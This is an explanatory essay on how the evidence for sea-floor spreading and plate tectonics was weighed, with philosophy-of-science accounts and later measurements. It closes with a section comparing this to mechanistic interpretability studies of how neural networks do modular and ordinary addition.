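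The philosopher Michael Ruse accepted that these conversions fitted Kuhn's account, but argued that much else did not. Geologists still preferred theories that explained many kinds of fact at once, and still believed in most of the same things, such as earthquakes and volcanoes. Frankel objected that geology had no single ruling paradigm to overthrow, because several theories had been competing for decades.

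Kuhn's supporters also expect revolutions to come from young scientists. Vine, Morgan, Sykes and Le Pichon were all about 30 in 1967, and McKenzie was 25. Le Pichon thinks most older scientists found the change harder because they had to disown positions they had taken in public. But Hess was born in 1906, the same year as Ewing, and Wilson was in his mid-fifties when he gave up fixism.

The heat-flow episode is hard to reconcile with incommensurability. Le Pichon did not believe Hess's model but could still calculate its predictions, and McKenzie, who did believe it, did much the same calculation. Both men regarded a threefold difference as a problem. They disagreed about which assumption was wrong until someone measured what they had both left out.

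### What made this evidence more persuasive?

By the late 1960s geophysicists could describe how the plates moved, but they did not know what force moved them. This counts against the familiar explanation that geologists rejected Wegener because he had no mechanism and accepted Hess because he supplied one. The historian Rachel Laudan (1981), in *The Recent Revolution in Geology and Kuhn's Theory of Scientific Change*, credits the philosopher David Hull with prompting her to ask why drift was accepted "in the continued absence of a mechanism". She points out that geologists had accepted isostasy, even though it seemed to conflict with a solid Earth, because the evidence for it was overwhelming. In her view, strong enough evidence could have won acceptance for drift in the same way.

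Laudan herself argues, however, that any mechanism conceivable in Wegener's day seemed to contradict physics. By the 1960s the driving force was merely unknown, a much milder objection. The lack of a plausible mechanism may therefore have been an obstacle in the 1920s, even though nobody had supplied a complete one by 1967.

Frankel put more weight on prediction. In 1979 he drew on the philosopher Imre Lakatos, who held that scientists protect the core of a theory by adjusting its less central assumptions, and that a theory gains ground when it successfully predicts something new. Frankel argued that drift won because of the prediction that the stripes would be symmetrical about the ridges. He later credited the agreement between the timescales from lavas, cores and stripes instead.

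*Henry Frankel*, a set of seminar slides, summarizes Frankel's tally of how theories gained support in the drift debate. Scientists often disposed of objections, mostly by arguing that their rivals' data were unreliable. Ewing's group said this about the magnetic data until it changed its mind in 1966–67. Theories seldom solved problems they weren't designed to solve, and on this view that is why the Eltanin-19 profile was impressive.

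Frankel counted a fact as new if supporters of the same theory had not already used a similar one for the same purpose. Nunan objected, using Bayesian reasoning, which updates odds by likelihood ratios, that such a fact would not impress a rival who could already explain it. But Nunan's own definition also has trouble explaining when sceptics changed their minds, because he found that some of the evidence from the 1950s already counted as new under it, and that evidence had not persuaded most Americans.

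McKenzie's explanation helps here. He argued that the magnetic evidence from land depended on a long chain of reasoning, including untested assumptions about the ancient field, and that such chains are rarely correct in the earth sciences. A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a result is *r* times as probable under drift as under fixed continents if the method is sound, and that there is a probability *ε* that the method is unsound. If an unsound method would give this result as often as drift would, whatever the continents had done, the likelihood ratio is

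1/[*ε* + (1 − *ε*)/*r*]

With *r* = 100, the ratio is about 3.3 if there is a 30 per cent chance that the method is unsound, and about 17 if that chance is 5 per cent. However large *r* is, the ratio cannot exceed 1/*ε*, so more results of the same kind will hardly sway a sceptic who distrusts the method. These numbers are illustrative, but the same reasoning explains why Americans could reasonably discount a decade of magnetic results from land and then respond to a profile whose symmetry they could see for themselves.

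In a related argument in 1988, Oreskes contrasted Wegener's evidence with that of the 1960s. Wegener's consisted largely of similarities between coastlines, rocks and fossils, and observers differed in how convincing they found it. The later evidence came from instruments and calculations. The contrast is useful but too sharp, because Irving's magnetic latitudes were also measurements and geophysicists judged the symmetry of Eltanin-19 by eye. Eltanin-19 had an advantage over matching coastlines because independent dates fixed where the reversals should appear.

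Oreskes also argues that, between the 1920s and the 1960s, American geologists loosened or abandoned the commitments that had led them to oppose continental drift. This helps explain why they were willing to reconsider it, but a change over forty years cannot explain why so many of them changed their minds within a year.

In 1989 Rachel Laudan and the philosopher Larry Laudan suggested that scientists disagree because they have different standards of proof, and agree once a theory meets the strictest standard, which the Laudans took to be a successful new prediction. The order in which scientists changed their minds fits this account well. Hess and Wilson needed the least proof, many British scientists accepted the evidence from land, and scientists at Lamont waited for the stripes. But the argument risks being circular, because anyone who changes sides late can be said to have had strict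 standards. The philosopher Matthias Kaiser replied that scientists with the same standards can still disagree if they interpret the observations through different theories. Le Pichon and McKenzie disagreed in this way about the heat flow.

### Social explanations

J. A. Stewart looked for social causes by comparing geologists' careers with the views they expressed on drift up to the 1950s. Geologists who had published more were more hostile to drift, which he attributed to their investment in orthodoxy. Those who knew the rocks of the southern hemisphere were more favourable, but this may mean they had seen better evidence. His data stop before the stripes, so they cannot explain what happened in 1966.

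The philosopher Miriam Solomon accepts that geologists were biased towards their own specialities, their own findings and the views of their colleagues. She argues that these biases helped, because a community of perfectly rational geologists would have taken much longer to agree. *The Devil is in the (historical) details* (2008) objects that arguably no theory, including plate tectonics, has ever met Solomon's standard for a proper consensus.

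Pablo Pellegrini goes further, arguing in a 2019 article that the debate ended because mobilists displaced fixists in universities and other institutions around the 1970s. He described fixism and mobilism as two "styles of thought", with fixism linked to creationist ideas and mobilism to evolutionary ones. Weber and Šešelja (2020), in *In Defence of Rationalist Accounts of the Continental Drift Debate*, replied that the quality of the theories explains the main developments. Wegener's version faced severe theoretical objections, while Hess's differed from it in crucial respects and soon won general acceptance. They add that bias in individual scientists would not undermine this explanation.

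*The Explanatory Coherence of Continental Drift* (1988) gives some support to their view of the 1920s. It used a computer program to represent how well each side's claims fitted together. Wegener's hypotheses fitted together very well from his own point of view, but from his opponents' point of view they conflicted with much that was generally known.

In *About the Reaction to Styles of Thought on the Continental Drift Debate*, Pellegrini (2022) answered that showing a theory to be better does not show that people accepted it for that reason. He is right about this, and also that Hess's theory did not win quickly. But his evidence for the delay includes the 1964 London symposium, where several distinguished scientists rejected the theory two years before Eltanin-19. Their rejection is what we would expect if geophysicists were waiting for a convincing test.

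His best evidence is a survey of geologists that Nitecki and colleagues published in 1978. It found that whether geologists accepted plate tectonics had relatively little to do with how well they knew the literature. Many geologists may therefore have relied on the judgement of specialists, or on what their colleagues thought. But the survey does not show why the specialists had changed their minds.

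Pellegrini (2023), in *We are All Rationalists, but it is not Enough*, claims that parties to a scientific controversy almost never admit that the other side was right, but several people in this one did. Runcorn gave up his explanation based on polar movement alone, in 1963 Wilson abandoned the view that continents stay fixed, and Le Pichon disowned his thesis within weeks of defending it. Le Pichon kept the same job under the same sceptical director, so a change of personnel cannot explain his decision. His account is a memoir written from the winning side, and he may have tidied his reasons in retrospect. Even so, Pellegrini's explanation works better for geology departments in the 1970s than for Lamont in 1966.

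### Duhem's argument against crucial experiments

The French physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that no experiment can decide conclusively between two theories in physics. Every prediction depends on the hypothesis being tested and on assumptions about the instruments and anything else that might affect the result. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be false, but the failure alone does not show which.

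Duhem added that refuting one theory does not prove its rival, because the truth may be something nobody has thought of. His example was Léon Foucault's demonstration in 1850 that light travels more slowly in water than in air. Many physicists thought this proved that light was a wave rather than a stream of particles. Duhem replied that it had refuted only the particle theory and its assumptions taken together, and that light might be neither a wave nor a stream of particles.

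Le Pichon's heat-flow calculation clearly illustrates the first problem. He based his prediction on Hess's hypothesis, a mantle temperature, and an unstated assumption that the measurements included all the heat. When the prediction failed, he blamed the hypothesis, whereas McKenzie changed the temperature. Both choices were logically permissible, but the error was in the assumption, which neither had noticed.

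Duhem's argument also applies to Eltanin-19. Heirtzler's electrical currents made it logically possible to accept the profile and reject spreading. But the currents would also have had to match the dates of reversals in lavas on land and produce the same sequence at the Reykjanes Ridge, and they would not have explained Sykes's earthquakes. Fixists could answer each result only by adding a new assumption. Mobilists had to explain away the heat flow and the trenches, and their explanations could be tested too. Duhem thought that scientists settle such cases by good sense, since logic cannot settle them.

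His point about other possibilities applied fully to the theory of an expanding Earth, which fitted both the stripes and the earthquakes. The historian Homer Le Grand argues that expansion lost partly because its supporters were few, had little authority and were inactive in the crucial years. The theory also faced a physical objection unrelated to magnetism. Ewing had long thought it absurd that the Earth's radius could have grown by 75 per cent in 100 million years, and most mobilists agreed.

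## Did later measurements bear out the reading?

The lava dates covered only a narrow strip of young floor beside each ridge. If the stripes recorded spreading, they also implied ages for floor hundreds of kilometres farther out, and drilling could test those ages.

### A timescale for 80 million years

Heirtzler, Dickson and colleagues (1968), in *Marine Magnetic Anomalies, Geomagnetic Field Reversals, and Motions of the Ocean Floor*, worked out the ages to be tested. They had traced the same sequence of anomalies through the North Pacific, South Pacific, South Atlantic and southern Indian oceans. To convert distances into ages, they used one profile across the South Atlantic and one date from lava, 3.35 million years for the start of the Gauss epoch, which gave a spreading rate of 1.9 cm a year. Like Pitman and Heirtzler in 1966, they assumed that the rate had never changed, which makes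 a boundary 950 km from the axis 50 million years old. Their list contains 171 reversals. In it, reversals become more frequent about 40 million years ago, not about 25 million years ago as Vine had suggested.

The dated part of the profile was only 64 km long, and the extrapolation went about 24 times as far. An error of 5 per cent in the lava date would shift the oldest boundaries by 4 million years. A change in the spreading rate could cause a larger error. If the ridge had slowed for a time, all the floor formed before then would be older than listed. Heirtzler and his colleagues wrote that the possible error "cannot be over emphasized".

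They chose the South Atlantic largely by elimination. The Indian Ocean profile was too short, and the North Pacific one was distorted near the ridge. The South Pacific's spreading rate seemed to have changed at least twice relative to the other oceans. Fossils also counted against the South Pacific. A timescale based on it gave an age of only 47 million years for anomaly 32, but in the North Pacific, sediment thought to be about 70 million years old reached almost to that anomaly, and the sea floor can't be younger than the sediment on it. A Cretaceous core from the South Atlantic also supported the older dates.

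A third piece of fossil evidence, a core from anomaly 6, was weaker than they suggested. The core was between 13 and 26 million years old, a range that included both their preferred age for the floor there, 20 to 22 million years, and the South Pacific figure of 14 million.

### Rotations and awkward boulders

The spreading rates also allowed a test that did not depend on the age of old floor. If a plate rotates about a fixed pole, as Backus had assumed for South America and Africa, the speed at which it leaves a ridge should be

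*v* = *v*ₘ sin *Δ*

where *Δ* is the angular distance from the pole and *v*ₘ is the greatest speed, reached 90° away. The fracture zones should also follow circles around the same pole. For the South Pacific, Heirtzler and colleagues calculated the pole once from 11 spreading rates and again from the directions of six fracture zones. The two results were 69° north, 57° west and 70° north, 62° west, only about 2° apart. If the stripes had nothing to do with plate motion, there would be no reason for their widths to give the same pole as the faults.

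The agreement was worse elsewhere. In the Atlantic, the two methods gave poles roughly 10° apart in latitude, and no single rotation fitted the Indian Ocean. Heirtzler and his colleagues concluded that the Indian Ocean had a more complicated pattern of motion. This was plausible, but it made the test less demanding there.

They also discussed a basalt boulder from Cobb Seamount in the north-east Pacific. Its potassium–argon age was 27 million years, but the stripes implied that the seamount was no more than 3.5 million years old. They suggested that ice had carried the boulder there. Two samples drilled from the seamount itself were less than 2 million years old, which supports this explanation.

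Another boulder, from the early Miocene, came from the point where the Atlantis fracture zone meets the Mid-Atlantic Ridge. They replied that its expected age was uncertain, because the site was within 10 km of the ridge axis on one side of the fault but about 60 km from the axis on the other. But at the rate of 1.25 cm a year they gave for a nearby part of the ridge, floor 60 km out is only about 5 million years old, much younger than the boulder. Ice or the fault might have moved the boulder, but nobody had shown that either did.

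### Drilling down to the basalt

Systematic drilling results were harder to dismiss than single boulders. The *Glomar Challenger* left Dakar in December 1968 on the third leg of the Deep Sea Drilling Project, with Arthur Maxwell and Richard Von Herzen of Woods Hole as chief scientists. They had chosen the sites in advance from the magnetic pattern. At all seven sites on the Mid-Atlantic Ridge, at about 30° south, the drill went through the sediment to basalt. Sediment starts to collect soon after the lava cools, so the fossils in the lowest sediment should give nearly the age of the floor.

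A teaching handout from SERC, a science-education centre, gives the results for the sites west of the ridge. The table compares them with the ages expected at a constant 1.9 cm a year:

| Site | Distance from ridge axis (km) | Age of lowest sediment (million years) | Age expected at 1.9 cm a year (million years) | Average rate from drilling (cm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 221 | 11 | 11.6 | 2.0 |
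| 15 | 422 | 24 | 22.2 | 1.8 |
| 14 | 745 | 38 | 39.2 | 2.0 |
| 19 | 1,010 | 49 | 53.2 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 1,303 | 67 | 68.6 | 1.9 |

These five points lie close to a fitted straight line, which has a slope of 2.0 cm a year and reaches zero age within 20 km of the ridge axis. If age were unrelated to distance, the chance of all five ages even increasing with distance would be 1 in 120. Site 21, 1,686 km out, can't be added to the fit because the drill stopped in sediment 76 million years old, and the basalt below must be older.

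The other two ridge sites were on the eastern side. The Deep Sea Drilling Project's *New Evidence of sea-floor spreading in the South Atlantic* (1969) reports that they fitted the same pattern, so the floor was apparently spreading symmetrically. The chief scientists noted some discrepancies between the fossil and magnetic ages but expected small adjustments to remove them.

Fossils show which sediment is older, but their ages in years come from radiometric dating of rocks elsewhere, and some of those dates were wrong. Heirtzler and his colleagues put the end of the Eocene epoch at 40 million years ago, but geologists now put it at about 34 million. Some of their magnetic dates were also too old. They dated anomaly 13 to about 38 million years, but its modern age is about 33.5 million. The close agreement in years was therefore partly luck, but the steady increase in age away from the ridge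 did not depend on these dates.

### Uniform sediment and hidden floor

The drilling also explained why seismic surveys had shown sediment of roughly the same thickness across the ridge, an old objection to spreading because older floor should have had time to collect more. At the drilled sites the sediment was between 70 and 175 m thick. The Deep Sea Drilling Project found that most of it had settled soon after the floor formed, at up to 2 cm per thousand years. At that rate, it would take only 3.5 to 9 million years to build up. Sedimentation slowed as the floor moved away from the ridge and sank into deeper water, where more of the chalky shells dissolved.

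A more serious objection was that the drill might have stopped in a sill, a sheet of basalt that forms when molten rock pushes sideways between layers of sediment and hardens. Much older sediment and sea floor could then have lain below. Maxwell and Von Herzen acknowledged that the basalt at some of their sites was a sill. On the ninth leg, in the Pacific, drillers reached basalt at eight sites and found baked sediment above it at all of them, according to the Deep Sea Drilling Project's *Scientific Objectives and Highlights*. The baking meant that the basalt there had intruded into existing sediment.

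The chief scientists replied that they would not expect sills covering an ancient floor to give such a regular sequence of ages. But they had drilled only a few feet into the basalt, so they could not check directly.

Drillers went much deeper when they returned to the area in 2022. *Expedition 390/393 summary* (Coggon, Teagle and colleagues, 2024) reports drilling about 342 m into volcanic crust some 61 million years old at one site and 120 m at another nearby. These depths rule out a thin sill hiding an older floor at either site. The original drilling was excellent evidence that the sea floor grows older away from the ridge. The summary calls it "definitive proof" of seafloor spreading, but an expanding Earth would have produced the same ages.

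The new sites also show how the assumption of a constant spreading rate could be wrong and still give useful dates. *Site U1560* (2024) gives a rate of about 2.55 cm a year for floor 315 km from the ridge, which the International Ocean Discovery Program (IODP) dates to 15.2 million years ago. IODP's *Site U1558 Summary* gives 1.95 cm a year for floor 1,067 km out and 49.2 million years old, and some of the oldest floor in the area formed at only 1.35 cm a year. But the average rates from the ridge to each of these two sites are 2.1 and 2.2 cm a year, because faster and slower periods partly cancelled out.

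Later timescales allow for these changes. Malinverno describes one from 1992 that fitted a smooth curve through nine radiometric dates in the South Atlantic. This made the South Atlantic's spreading rate vary smoothly, but the rates at other ridges changed abruptly, which suggested that some of those abrupt changes were errors in the timescale. In 2020 he and his colleagues used 154 ship tracks from several oceans, including part of Eltanin-19, to find the dates between 84 and 33 million years ago that kept the spreading rates at all the ridges as steady as possible.

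### The age of the last reversal

By 1979, better values for the decay rate of potassium and more lava samples had raised the lava-based age of the last full reversal from 0.70 to 0.73 million years.

A larger correction came from dating reversals against changes in the Earth's orbit. Slow changes in the orbit and in the tilt of the Earth's axis affect the climate, and astronomers can calculate when these changes happened. Oxygen isotopes in the shells of microscopic sea creatures record the resulting ice ages. Geologists can date a reversal in a sediment core without measuring argon by matching the core's isotopes to the calculated cycles. Suganuma, Okada and colleagues (2015), in *Age of Matuyama-Brunhes boundary constrained by U/Pb zircon dating*, note that the widely used age of 780,000 years for this boundary came from this method and that argon–argon dates from Hawaiian lavas supported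 it.

Argon–argon dating refines the potassium–argon method. A reactor first converts some of the potassium in the sample into argon-39, so the laboratory can measure both potassium and argon from the same gas. If some of the gas stays trapped in the crystals, the ratio between the two is largely unaffected. In the older method, trapped argon made a rock seem too young, which probably explains part of the error in the 1960s.

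Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *10Be records of the Matuyama-Brunhes polarity reversal in the northeastern Chinese loess*, put the reversal at 773,000 years ago, give or take 3,000. They located it using beryllium-10 instead of magnetism. Cosmic rays produce beryllium-10 in the atmosphere, and the Earth's magnetic field keeps some of those rays out. The field weakens during a reversal, so more beryllium-10 forms and settles on the ground. The team measured 150 samples of loess, a wind-blown dust, from a site north-west of Beijing. After correcting for the effect of rainfall, they found a clear peak in beryllium-10. The same peak occurs at about the same age in marine sediments and Antarctic ice.

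The loess's own magnetism did not record the reversal reliably. At this site the reversal appears in a much older layer, apparently because later magnetization replaced the original. At two other sites it appears about 25,000 years too early. This supports the old worry that rock and sediment do not always keep their original magnetization, although an error of this size would have made little difference to the ocean stripes.

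The beryllium peak does not supply a date by itself, so Tang and colleagues dated their layers by matching them to the marine climate record. Their result therefore depends on the same orbital cycles as earlier ones. *High precision 40Ar/39Ar dating of Pleistocene tuffs* gives a slightly older age of 783,400 years, based on volcanic ash. The remaining disagreement is about 10,000 years, or little more than 1 per cent.

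### Measuring the plates directly

Plates move only a few centimetres a year, and nobody could measure positions well enough to detect this until the 1980s. Wegener had earlier thought that an apparent change in Greenland's longitude measured continental drift, but Le Pichon says the change turned out to be measurement error.

One successful method used pairs of radio telescopes on different continents. Both telescopes record the same distant source, and the difference in the signal's arrival time depends on how far apart they are. Radio waves travel 30 cm in a billionth of a second, so measuring the distance to within 1 cm requires timing to about 0.03 billionths of a second. Repeating the measurement over several years shows whether the distance is changing. Laser measurements to satellites and, later, GPS gave similar information for many more places.

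By the early 1990s geophysicists could compare these results with NUVEL-1, a global model that calculated plate speeds from magnetic stripes formed in roughly the last 3 million years. The directly measured speeds were on average 6 per cent lower than the model's. In 1994 Charles DeMets and his colleagues recalculated the model with the corrected reversal dates. The stripes had taken longer to form than previously thought, so the calculated speeds fell by about 4 per cent, and the average difference shrank to less than 2 per cent. The closer match was impressive because the corrected dates came from orbital cycles and argon dating, not from measurements of plate motion.

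Direct measurements also ruled out rapid expansion of the Earth, at least today. The radius would have to grow by about 15 mm a year to account for the young sea floor, but in 2011 Xiaoping Wu and his colleagues estimated its growth at 0.1 mm a year, with an uncertainty of 0.2 mm.

Much earlier, the seismologists Jack Oliver and Bryan Isacks of Lamont had used earthquakes to show that the old floor sinks into the mantle at the trenches. If the Earth were expanding, the plates would not have to meet at all. Le Pichon then assumed that the Earth stayed the same size, divided its surface into six plates, and used the spreading at the ridges to calculate how fast plates should meet at the trenches. He reports that the results agreed very well with the earthquakes there.

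### Which rocks carry the stripes?

Vine and Matthews modelled magnetized blocks many kilometres thick. Later work put the strongest source in the lavas of about the top 500 m of the crust. The vertical sheets of rock beneath them, which fed the eruptions, are generally less magnetic. The gabbro below that, formed from magma that cooled slowly underground, is less magnetic than the lava but forms a much thicker layer, so it can contribute substantially. At some slow ridges, mantle rock altered by seawater adds to the signal. Geophysicists still disagree about how much each layer contributes, and the contributions probably differ from ridge to ridge.

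The boundaries between stripes are also less tidy than the vertical walls in the early models. Lava can flow several kilometres from the ridge axis and cover sea floor of the opposite polarity. Deep rock cools later than the lava above it, so its boundary slopes. In the 1970s, the first holes drilled several hundred metres into Atlantic crust passed through rock of both polarities, and some of the rock had tilted. A ship's magnetometer averages over several kilometres of such rock, so the stripes reliably record the average polarity even though a single sample can easily have the opposite one.

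Seawater probably explains why Pitman and Heirtzler needed a more strongly magnetized central block. It seeps through the young lava and oxidizes the magnetic minerals, which weakens their magnetization. The cores that Coggon and colleagues describe show that seawater went on altering the crust for millions to tens of millions of years. This circulation also carries away the heat missing from Le Pichon's measurements. Coggon and colleagues note that the shortfall in conducted heat is detectable, on average, in crust up to 65 million years old.

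### Sea floor without clear stripes

The long Cretaceous period without reversals explains only some of the sea floor that lacks stripes. Near large rivers, for instance, magma may intrude into thick sediment and cool slowly instead of erupting as lava, which produces a weaker and less orderly magnetization. Faults and later volcanoes can also break up the pattern.

The stripes are hardest to read on the Jurassic floor of the western Pacific, much of which is more than 155 million years old. Magnetometers at the sea surface detect only faint anomalies there. The field seems to have been weak at the time and may have reversed very often. If it had reversed ten times in a million years while the floor moved at 4.5 cm a year, the stripes would be 4.5 km wide. Under 6 km of water, their anomalies would have an amplitude of only about 18 gammas in the forward model used earlier, even with strongly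 magnetized lava and the field at its most favourable angle.

Magnetometers towed close to the bottom do detect narrow bands there. Researchers still disagree about how many of these record complete reversals and how many record only changes in the field's strength. They can't tell the two apart from the stripes alone, without a well-dated record on land for comparison.

### The remaining dissenters

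Vladimir Beloussov, an influential Soviet geologist, thought that oceans formed when continental crust sank and changed into oceanic crust. He argued around 1970 that spreading required implausible precision, because the two sides would match only if each new sheet of magma split the previous one down the middle. But the splits don't have to be exact. The newest rock is the hottest and weakest, so magma usually rises within a few kilometres of the same line. Small errors to either side average out and only blur the edges of the stripes.

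Beloussov also pointed out that the mantle beneath continents differs from the mantle beneath oceans down to great depths, so a thin continental raft could not simply have slid over it. This was a good argument against Wegener's version of drift. But in plate tectonics, the continent moves together with a layer of mantle attached to it, which is typically about 100 km thick and extends deeper under the oldest continents.

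Arthur Meyerhoff, an American petroleum geologist, and his father Howard attacked the magnetic evidence in 1972. They argued that the stripes curve around the ancient cores of the continents and date from the Precambrian, more than 500 million years ago. They also thought that the distribution of old salt and coal deposits fitted the continents' present positions. If they were right about the stripes, the basalt under the South Atlantic sediment must have covered a far older floor, with the basalt nearest the ridge on each side arriving last. They gave no good reason for this order, or for why the ancient stripes beneath the basalt should match reversals from the last few million years.

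Harold Jeffreys, who had helped defeat Wegener's theory in the 1920s, rejected plate tectonics until his death in 1989. His main objection was that the mantle was too strong to flow far enough for convection or drift. He based this on a law for how rock deforms under stress, which he derived from the way earthquake waves die away and from a 14-month wobble in the Earth's rotation.

Jeffreys's calculation was sound if the law held over all timescales, but he had tested it only over periods from seconds to a little more than a year. Hot rock under steady stress also deforms by other processes, which become important over thousands of years. Parts of Scandinavia, for example, are still rising by almost 1 cm a year because the mantle is flowing back after the last ice sheet melted. By the time Jeffreys died, radio telescopes had also measured the plates moving at speeds his law did not allow.

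## Has any computation inside a neural network been read as clearly?

Geophysicists had to infer the structure of rock that they mostly could not reach. Researchers who study neural networks can inspect every number in a network exactly, but there may be billions of them, and nobody wrote the procedure the network follows. Training adjusts the numbers automatically until the outputs are good, and it leaves no description of how the network gets its answers.

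Arithmetic is a good test of whether anyone can work this out, because researchers know the right answer to every problem.

### Activations, features and interventions

A network's weights are numbers that are set during training and then stay fixed. Its activations are the numbers it computes from those weights and a particular input. Most of the networks described here are transformers, the design behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Components called attention heads carry information from one token to another, and layers of neurons transform the numbers at each token. Finally, the network gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and predicts the token with the highest one.

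GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, has 4,096 activations for each token between layers. Together they define a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A feature is a direction or pattern in this space that researchers interpret as standing for one concept. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, can find a direction that predicts some property of the input. Finding such a direction shows that the activations contain information about the property, but not that the network uses it.

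Researchers test whether the network uses a signal by changing an activation and watching the output. In ablation, they set the activation to zero or to its average. In patching, they replace it with the activation from another input. Suppose a model is processing "30 + 5 =" and a researcher patches in the activations for 12 in place of those for 30. If the answer changes from 35 to 17, those activations carried the number that the model added. Geophysicists had no such test because they could not alter the magnetic stripes on the sea floor and observe the effect.

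Features alone don't explain how a network combines them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) says this requires circuits, which are sets of connected components that produce a behaviour together.

### Addition on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, worked out how a small transformer adds two numbers modulo 113, which means finding the remainder after dividing their sum by 113. For example, 60 + 80 is 140, so the answer is 27. The network had one layer, with four attention heads and 512 neurons, and was trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It quickly memorized these but failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the other sums right, so it had learned more than a list of answers. This delayed improvement is called grokking.

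Nanda and colleagues found that the embeddings vary in waves as the numbers go from 0 to 112. Only six of the 56 possible frequencies had appreciable strength, and the later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. At frequency *k*, the network places the number *n* at an angle *wn* around a circle, where *w* = 2π*k*/113. Adding two numbers then means adding their angles. A full turn leads back to the same place, so the resulting angle depends only on the sum's remainder after division by 113.

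The network works with sines and cosines instead of the angles themselves. It combines them according to the identities

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

and gives each possible answer *c* a score of

cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) = cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) cos(*wc*) + sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) sin(*wc*)

This score is 1 when *c* is the right answer. At frequency 14, each step from one number to the next is 44.6°, so 60 lies at 156.1° and 80 at 328.1°. The angles add up to 484.2°, or 124.2° after subtracting a full turn, which is where 27 lies.

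A single frequency would not be reliable. On this circle 35 lies only about 3° from 27 and scores almost as high. The other frequencies separate the two:

| Frequency | Score for 27 | Score for 35 | Score for 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1 | 0.998 | 0.994 |
| 35 | 1 | −0.990 | 0.962 |
| 41 | 1 | 0.819 | 0.341 |
| 42 | 1 | 0.986 | 0.945 |
| 52 | 1 | −0.418 | −0.651 |
| Total | 5 | 1.40 | 2.59 |

If all five frequencies count equally, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 43 and 11, and both score far below the correct answer. The real network weights the frequencies somewhat unequally.

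### Removing the frequencies

The network produces more than 1.4 million logits over all pairs of inputs. Nanda and colleagues fitted them with five cosines, one for each frequency, adjusting only the strength of each. The fit explained 95 per cent of the variance.

They then tested the explanation by ablation. They measured performance by the loss, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network assigns to the right answer. Guessing among 113 numbers gives a loss of 4.73, while the intact network's loss was 0.00000024. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, but removing any other frequency did no harm. When they removed everything except the five, the loss fell by 70 per cent, so the rest was apparently noise. The neurons affect the logits mainly along ten directions, a sine and a cosine for each frequency. Blocking those ten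 raised the loss to 5.27, worse than guessing.

Nanda and colleagues also trained the same design from four other random starting points:

| Run | Frequencies used | Loss, intact | Loss without these frequencies | Loss with only these frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.5 | 5.7 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 11 | 6.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.7 | 5.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
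| 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.8 | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Each network used the same method with different frequencies. Geologists needed only one new number, the spreading rate, to explain a new ridge, whereas researchers need several frequencies to explain a new network and have to read them from its weights. The explanation still has to pass a strict test, because the same frequencies must appear in the embeddings, the neurons and the logits. In the main network, a single frequency accounted for more than 85 per cent of the variance in 433 of the 512 neurons. Replacing all 433 with simple formulas raised the loss by only 3 per cent.

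### The same circle, a different algorithm

A network can place numbers on circles and get every sum right without adding angles this way. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two small transformers to add modulo 59. One had a standard design, and in the other they fixed the attention so that it could not multiply waves together. Both networks arranged the numbers in almost perfect circles. The standard one used the method Nanda and colleagues had found, which Zhong and colleagues call the Clock. The other used a different method, which they call the Pizza.

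The Pizza method takes the point halfway between the two numbers. On a clock face, 1 and 3 add up to 4, and their midpoint lies on the line that joins 2 and 8 through the centre. Other pairs that add up to 4 modulo 12, such as 12 and 4 or 6 and 10, have midpoints on the same line, so the line gives the answer. But the method fails for numbers directly opposite each other. The midpoints of 1 and 7 and of 2 and 8 are both at the centre, although the sums are different. The network avoids this problem by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another.

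The two methods give different scores for a possible answer *c*:

Clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

Pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The extra factor lowers the Pizza network's confidence when the two inputs are far apart on the circle. Zhong and colleagues compared both formulas with the logits of the network with fixed attention, one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variance and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The Clock formula is wrong for this network, but it fit this well because it is mostly the same as the Pizza formula. A good fit is therefore weak evidence for an algorithm unless researchers have compared it with the fit of a plausible rival.

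Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock as Zhong and colleagues increased the role of attention. Many networks used neither method. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles, and only 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers did. These results show that checking a network's answers cannot reveal its method. The percentages don't show how common circles are in ordinary networks, because Zhong and colleagues deliberately weakened the attention in many of theirs and set a strict standard for a circle.

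*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes a single abstract algorithm for the task. If this is right, Clock and Pizza may differ only in how they carry it out. Researchers still usually describe the computation in terms of waves. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) uses waves to explain how a two-layer network adds and how training produces the frequencies.

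### Numbers on a helix

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2 per cent and Llama3.1-8B 98.0 per cent.

In all three models, the activations for a number fit a generalized helix, which combines a straight line with circles of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. The circle of period 10 gives the last digit, and the circle of period 2 shows whether the number is odd or even. To add 35 to 27, a model could move 5 steps from 7 to 2 on the circle of period 10, and 35 steps from 27 to 62 on the circle of period 100. The straight line distinguishes 62 from numbers such as 162, which have the same position on every circle.

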